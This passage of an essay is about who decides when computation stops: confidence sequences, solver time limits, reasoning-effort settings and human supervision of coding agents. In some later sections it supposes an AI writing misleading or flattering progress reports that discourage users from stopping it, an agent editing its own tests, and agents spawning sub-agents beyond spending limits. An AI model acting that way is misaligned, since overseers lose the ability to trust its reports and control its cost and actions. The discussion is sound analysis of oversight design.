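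A *confidence sequence* gives the guarantee she needs. An ordinary interval Cₜ for a quantity θ satisfies

P(θ in Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α, for each t separately

where t is the time or sample size and α is the permitted error rate. A confidence sequence satisfies

P(θ in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, at least 95% of runs never display an interval that misses the true value. This guarantee therefore holds whatever the user's reason for stopping, even if she stops because she likes the answer.

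One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the average. Each gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the records will contradict his value, at odds that would be fair if the value were true. The interval contains every value whose gambler has never reached twenty dollars. The gambler for the true value is playing a fair game, so his chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most one in twenty, however long he plays. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true value is therefore also at most one in twenty.

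For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation s, one betting strategy gives a margin of

(s/n) · √((n + ρ) · ln((n + ρ) / (ρα²)))

The designer chooses ρ beforehand to make the interval relatively narrow at the sample sizes that matter most. The next table uses ρ = 200 and the same query, with margins in minutes.

| Seconds | Records | Ordinary margin | Margin valid at all times |
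|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.96 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

After sixteen seconds, the interval is 55% wider than the ordinary one, but it lets the dispatcher stop at any moment for any reason. To reach the ordinary margin of 0.49, the dispatcher must wait about 40 seconds, two and a half times as long. If the display updates only ten times, a simpler remedy is to show 99.5% intervals. All ten then hold together with a probability of at least 95%, and they need about twice as many records for the same width.

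A valid interval would have helped the student who waited because of a wide error bar, but it would probably have made little difference to participants who looked only at the middle of each bar. It also can't correct for records that arrive in a biased order.

A program can also hide details until it has enough data to show them reliably. In *I've Seen “Enough”*, Rahman, Aliakbarpour and colleagues built a tool called IncVisage that first draws a trend over 36 points as a single flat line at the overall average. When it has enough data, it splits the line in two, perhaps showing that the last six points are higher than the first thirty. Each later step splits one more segment, so the largest features appear first. The user sees fewer random spikes that could tempt her to stop, but a real spike also stays hidden until the program splits the line around it.

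Rahman, Aliakbarpour and colleagues report that users decided effectively when to stop with this display, especially compared with ordinary online sampling. The program controls what appears and when, but the user still decides how long it runs. If the comparison holds up, better displays can help people make that decision well.

### What the person knows about the cost of waiting

None of these experiments compared people with a monitor on the same task or measured what each participant gave up by waiting, so they can't show who stopped at the right time. In the experiments by Procopio and colleagues, stopping times averaged 14 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15. Some of that variation must come from differences between tasks. The rest could mean that many people chose badly when to stop, or that participants with other paid work to do had good reason to stop sooner than those with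 a free evening.

The students' comments suggest that the burden of waiting varies between people. Several disliked the delayed charts because the wait interrupted their thinking, but one used the loading time to think, and another used it to do something else. A program that applied the same penalty per second of waiting to all of them would have been inaccurate for some.

A dispatcher who knows the driver can make fairly large timing errors before that knowledge stops being an advantage. In the earlier example with cheap and expensive days, a dispatcher who knows the day's cost and stops perfectly nets $10.10 on average, while a monitor that knows only the average cost nets $9.30. If she always stops a third too early, she still nets $9.46. If she always waits 50% longer than she should, she nets $9.24, about the same as the monitor.

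If the cost is the same every day, the monitor has that information too, and the same errors only lose her money.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Procopio and colleagues stored their charts' updates in advance and showed the same sequence to everyone in a group, so a monitor could process the same updates the participants saw. The experimenters would charge participants for each second, at a price that changed from question to question. They would give the monitor the actual price in some trials and only the average price in others. The difference in the monitor's results between these trials would measure how much private knowledge of urgency is worth, and the participants' results would show how much of that knowledge people use.

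The findings for charts might not apply to reasoning models, because these experiments gave people a visible estimate and usually a margin of error. Someone waiting for a reasoning model may see a long argument in progress, or only a sign that the model is still working, and neither shows how likely the final answer is to be right.

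## Who sets the limit in deployed systems

Firms that plan their rounds with commercial software often use an optimization solver, a general program for routing, scheduling and similar problems written as equations. Solvers give users more ways to stop a run than the dispatcher's planner does, and the documentation for Gurobi's solver explains each one.

### Solvers that report a gap

During a run, the solver keeps the best solution it has found and a bound that no solution can beat. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* defines the gap between them as

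|bound − best solution| / |best solution|

If the tour is 120 kilometres long and the lower bound is 90, the gap is 25%. Unlike the fixed spanning-tree bound described earlier, the solver's bound keeps rising, so the gap can shrink to almost zero, which proves that the tour is nearly optimal.

The user can tell the solver to stop at a chosen gap, after a chosen time, or at whichever comes first, for example at a 10% gap or after 60 seconds. The user can also write the rule for a simple run-time monitor. Gurobi describes one for a user who needs a gap of 1% but would like a smaller one if it takes less than five minutes. The user sets a five-minute limit and, if the gap is still above 1% by then, raises the limit and lets the run continue until the gap reaches 1%.

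A program can apply the user's rules for setting the time limit. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* explains that a callback, code the user writes and the solver calls during a run, can change the limit. *Parameter Groups* suggests basing the new limit on the value of the current solution. The solver may run well past a limit before it checks whether to stop.

Time limits also make results hard to repeat. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Guidelines*, two identical runs with the same limit in seconds can stop at different points and return different solutions. A limit in units of work avoids this. One unit takes very roughly a second, but the time depends on the machine and the problem. The dispatcher therefore gets a repeatable plan but doesn't know exactly when it will arrive.

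The user can also set the solver to concentrate on finding good solutions, on proving that the current one is optimal, or on improving the bound. She can have it stop working on the proof after a set time and look for better solutions for the rest of the run.

### Robots cut off by their controllers

In a robot, the limit usually comes from another program. For example, a navigation controller that needs a new path twice a second might give the planner half a second and then use the best path available. If there is none, the robot follows the old path or stops. A person couldn't stop the planner by hand that often, so an engineer chooses the half second when she configures the robot, long before the run and without knowing which obstacles it will meet.

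### From token budgets to effort levels

Companies that sell reasoning models have let users control how long a model reasons mainly by setting a number of tokens or choosing a named level of effort. The AI company Anthropic used token budgets for its older Claude models. Its *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target, not a strict cap, and warns that the model may stop well before reaching it. On newer models, the user chooses one of up to five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort "soft guidance". At every level, the model determines for each request whether to reason at all.

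By late 2026, Anthropic had largely moved from limits set by the user to lengths chosen by the model. It discouraged token budgets on Claude Opus 4.6 and rejected them on Claude 4.7 and later models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* notes that users could still switch reasoning off on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but not on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same restrictions for Fable 5.2. It adds that, in Anthropic's tests, asking in the prompt for a direct answer did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, although this usually worked on Fable 5.1. Google may have moved in the same direction. A table in Docker's documentation shows that Gemini 2.5 accepts a number of tokens, while Gemini 3 accepts a level from minimal to high. In the same table, OpenAI's models take named levels, with medium as the default.

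Anthropic recommends letting the model decide how long to compute when it receives a mix of simple and complex requests. The same problem arises with easy and hard delivery rounds, where adapting to each round beat the best single limit by 5%. But Anthropic says manual budgets are still useful for people who need predictable delays or precise control of spending.

Users of the newer models can still set one hard limit, a cap on the total output of each request, which covers both reasoning and answer. If the cap is too low, the model can use all of it on reasoning. The user then pays for the reasoning but gets no answer, as when someone stops a contract algorithm early. In the experiments on interrupted reasoning, the software avoided this by ending the reasoning and making the model answer, which a cap on total output doesn't do.

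### Coding agents that people can interrupt

A coding agent edits files, runs programs and uses the results to decide what to do next. The most complete figures on how people supervise such agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code's user must approve each action, and can also interrupt the agent while it works.

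Half of all turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) last less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. The remaining turns, more than nine in ten, usually seem to end because the agent has finished or has a question.

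Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common causes were:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To correct it or supply technical context | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a request | 13% |
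| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval | 11% |

Only the second and third reasons for interrupting are clearly about how long the agent ran, and they account for 24% of interruptions. Correcting the agent or changing the task accounts for 37%, so people use this stop button at least as much to redirect the work as to end it. A monitor that only compared progress with time spent would miss most of these reasons.

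When the agent stops on its own, the user regains some control, but the agent chooses when to stop. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

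### Defaults that decide for the user

A user may have every control she needs and still leave the decision to the tool by keeping the default settings. Gurobi has no time limit by default, and its default gap is small but not zero, so the solver runs until it has proved that its solution is very nearly optimal. If the required gap is 0.01%, a tour of 120 kilometres has to be within 12 metres of the bound. Few dispatchers would knowingly keep a driver waiting for that precision. According to Gurobi, the solver sometimes finds the optimal solution while the gap is still large, perhaps 40%, and spends the rest of the run proving that it is optimal.

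A reasoning model's default effort level can change when the user switches models. A request that doesn't specify a level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that such a request still succeeds, so the user can notice the change only in the cost, delay and results. Specifying a level helps only partly because, as Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5.1, *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, notes, the same level name does not correspond to the same amount of reasoning on different models.

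A setting can also lose its effect without an error message. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, accepts a limit on reasoning tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it. A user who wrote her program for the previous model may believe she still controls the length of the reasoning.

These cases show what happens to people who keep the defaults, but not how many do. Claude Code offers some evidence on a different setting, which controls whether the agent needs approval to act. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act entirely without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Many users eventually change this default, though most sessions still don't use full automatic approval. The default is also to ask the user for approval, so keeping it doesn't hand the decision to the tool.

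### A cap too high to matter

The choice of how long to compute also returns to the tool when the user's limit is so high that runs nearly always end before reaching it. When a cap cuts off a model's answer, Anthropic advises raising the cap if quality matters, or lowering the effort if the model has reasoned too much. Raising the cap is sensible if the reasoning was needed, but a user who keeps raising it ends up with a cap that never takes effect. Her spending then depends on when the model stops, within the range that the effort level encourages.

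Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens per request, at $40 per million, so the output of one request costs at most $5.12 even with the highest possible cap. An agent makes a new request after each round of actions, and each request has its own cap, so the output of 50 requests could cost up to $256. If the task normally costs $3, that ceiling would limit the bill if something went badly wrong, but it would not affect an ordinary run.

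By contrast, the $300 limit in Epoch AI's test on open mathematical problems ended nearly every attempt. A user can find out whether a limit matters by counting how often runs reach it.

### Progress reports written by the tool

Someone watching a run has to rely on the progress shown on the screen, and even an accurate measure can mislead her because it depends on what the solver has been working on. According to Gurobi, having the solver spend more time looking for solutions can produce better ones but slows progress on the bound. Suppose one run has found a tour of 120 kilometres with a lower bound of 108, and another has found a tour of 116 with a lower bound of 100. The gap between tour and bound, as a percentage of the tour's length, is 10% in the first run and 13.8% in the second. A dispatcher who stops at 10% would accept the first tour but keep the second run going, even though its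 tour is already shorter.

With a reasoning model, the report is in words. Claude users can see a summary of its reasoning or nothing, and they pay for the full reasoning either way. Fable 5.1 added readable progress updates between actions, which Anthropic offers as a test feature. For example, a user might read that the agent has found the fault and only needs to run the tests, and she will wait if she believes it.

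*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. The same could happen with a progress report. If developers trained a system on whether users let it finish, it could learn to write reports that discourage them from stopping, without anyone intending this. This argument doesn't rest on a documented case, but the chart experiments showed that five seconds of misleading display could make people stop too early, so an overly optimistic report could plausibly make them wait too long.

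A user can reduce this risk by relying on measures that the agent doesn't write. For a coding agent, she could check the bill and the number of tests passed, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. The interface for Claude reports how many tokens went into reasoning, which indicates how much computation the agent has used but not how much progress it has made.

### One person and thousands of runs

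The cases so far involve one person watching one run. Attention becomes a larger problem when agents take many steps or when many agents run at once. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

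The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By September, the company reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Suppose someone checks each agent every 45 minutes. If a check takes ten seconds, one person can cover 270 agents, and the platform needs about 111 people. But ten seconds is hardly enough to judge whether an agent has misunderstood a programming task. At five minutes per check, one person can cover nine agents, and the platform needs over 3,300 people.

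At that scale, people can only set limits as policy. For example, a company could allow $5 for a routine repair and $50 for an investigation, stop any agent that reaches its limit, and have a person inspect a random sample of runs. One objection is that nobody then decides when any particular agent stops. Gwern also argues on economic grounds that competition will push companies to remove the slow human step.

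A policy set by people is still a limit from outside the program. The dispatcher did the same thing on a smaller scale when she set one limit for both easy and hard rounds. She lost little by doing so, and the program played no part in setting it. A policy for thousands of runs deserves far more thought than the decision to stop a single run, because a mistake in it affects all of them. The company can also test the policy on past runs before using it.

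This reply is right if the policy meets two conditions. First, software that the agents can't alter must enforce it. A spending cap enforced by the platform qualifies, but an instruction to use medium effort doesn't, because the effect of "medium" varies between models. Second, the policy must limit the total as well as each part. At high effort levels, Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting additional agents to review its own work, and warns that these can account for a large part of a session's cost. If 30,000 agents have limits of $5 each, the most they can spend is $150,000. If each starts three more agents with their own $5 limits, the maximum under the same policy rises to $600,000.

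A policy still leaves out what people know about a particular run. In the earlier example, where waiting cost more on some days than on others, a rule based on the average cost did worse than a dispatcher who knew that day's cost. A company could recover some of this information by asking whoever submits a task how urgent it is, which takes a few seconds per task and doesn't require anyone to watch the run.

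### Limiting time and limiting actions

A time limit gives good control over a solver because the solver only computes. If a dispatcher stops one that is planning van routes, the vans are still in the yard and the worst result is a poor plan. An agent can also act, and the harm it does may have little to do with how long it runs. It can delete a folder in less than a second, so even a ten-minute limit wouldn't prevent that. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If it has installed a repair on only half of a firm's servers, the servers may no longer work together, and stopping it earlier or later might have been safer.

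Of the nearly one million actions that Anthropic examined, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 (0.8%) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most coding runs may contain none and some customer-service runs may contain many. Anthropic can't tell which actions were real and which were part of tests.

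A tighter limit can make a run less safe. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort controls how much work the agent does overall, not just how long it reasons. It recommends more effort if the agent skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a change partway through. An agent told to do less may make a risky change but skip the check that would have caught a mistake.

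The user can also limit the agent's actions by denying it access to the customer database, having it work on a copy of the files, or requiring approval before each action. As Claude Code's users gain experience, they require approval for fewer actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic considers this a reasonable way to supervise and argues against rules requiring approval for every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for work that can be undone. But interrupting can't replace approval for actions that can't be undone, because the user may see the action only after it has happened.

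A firm could therefore require approval only for irreversible actions. If they make up 0.8% of the total, a person would have to approve one action in 125. But these actions are hard to recognize in advance. Claude classified the actions in Anthropic's study from records, where an error only changes a statistic. If a live system failed to recognize an irreversible action, the agent would be able to send the email without approval, and the customer might read it before the dispatcher pressed stop.
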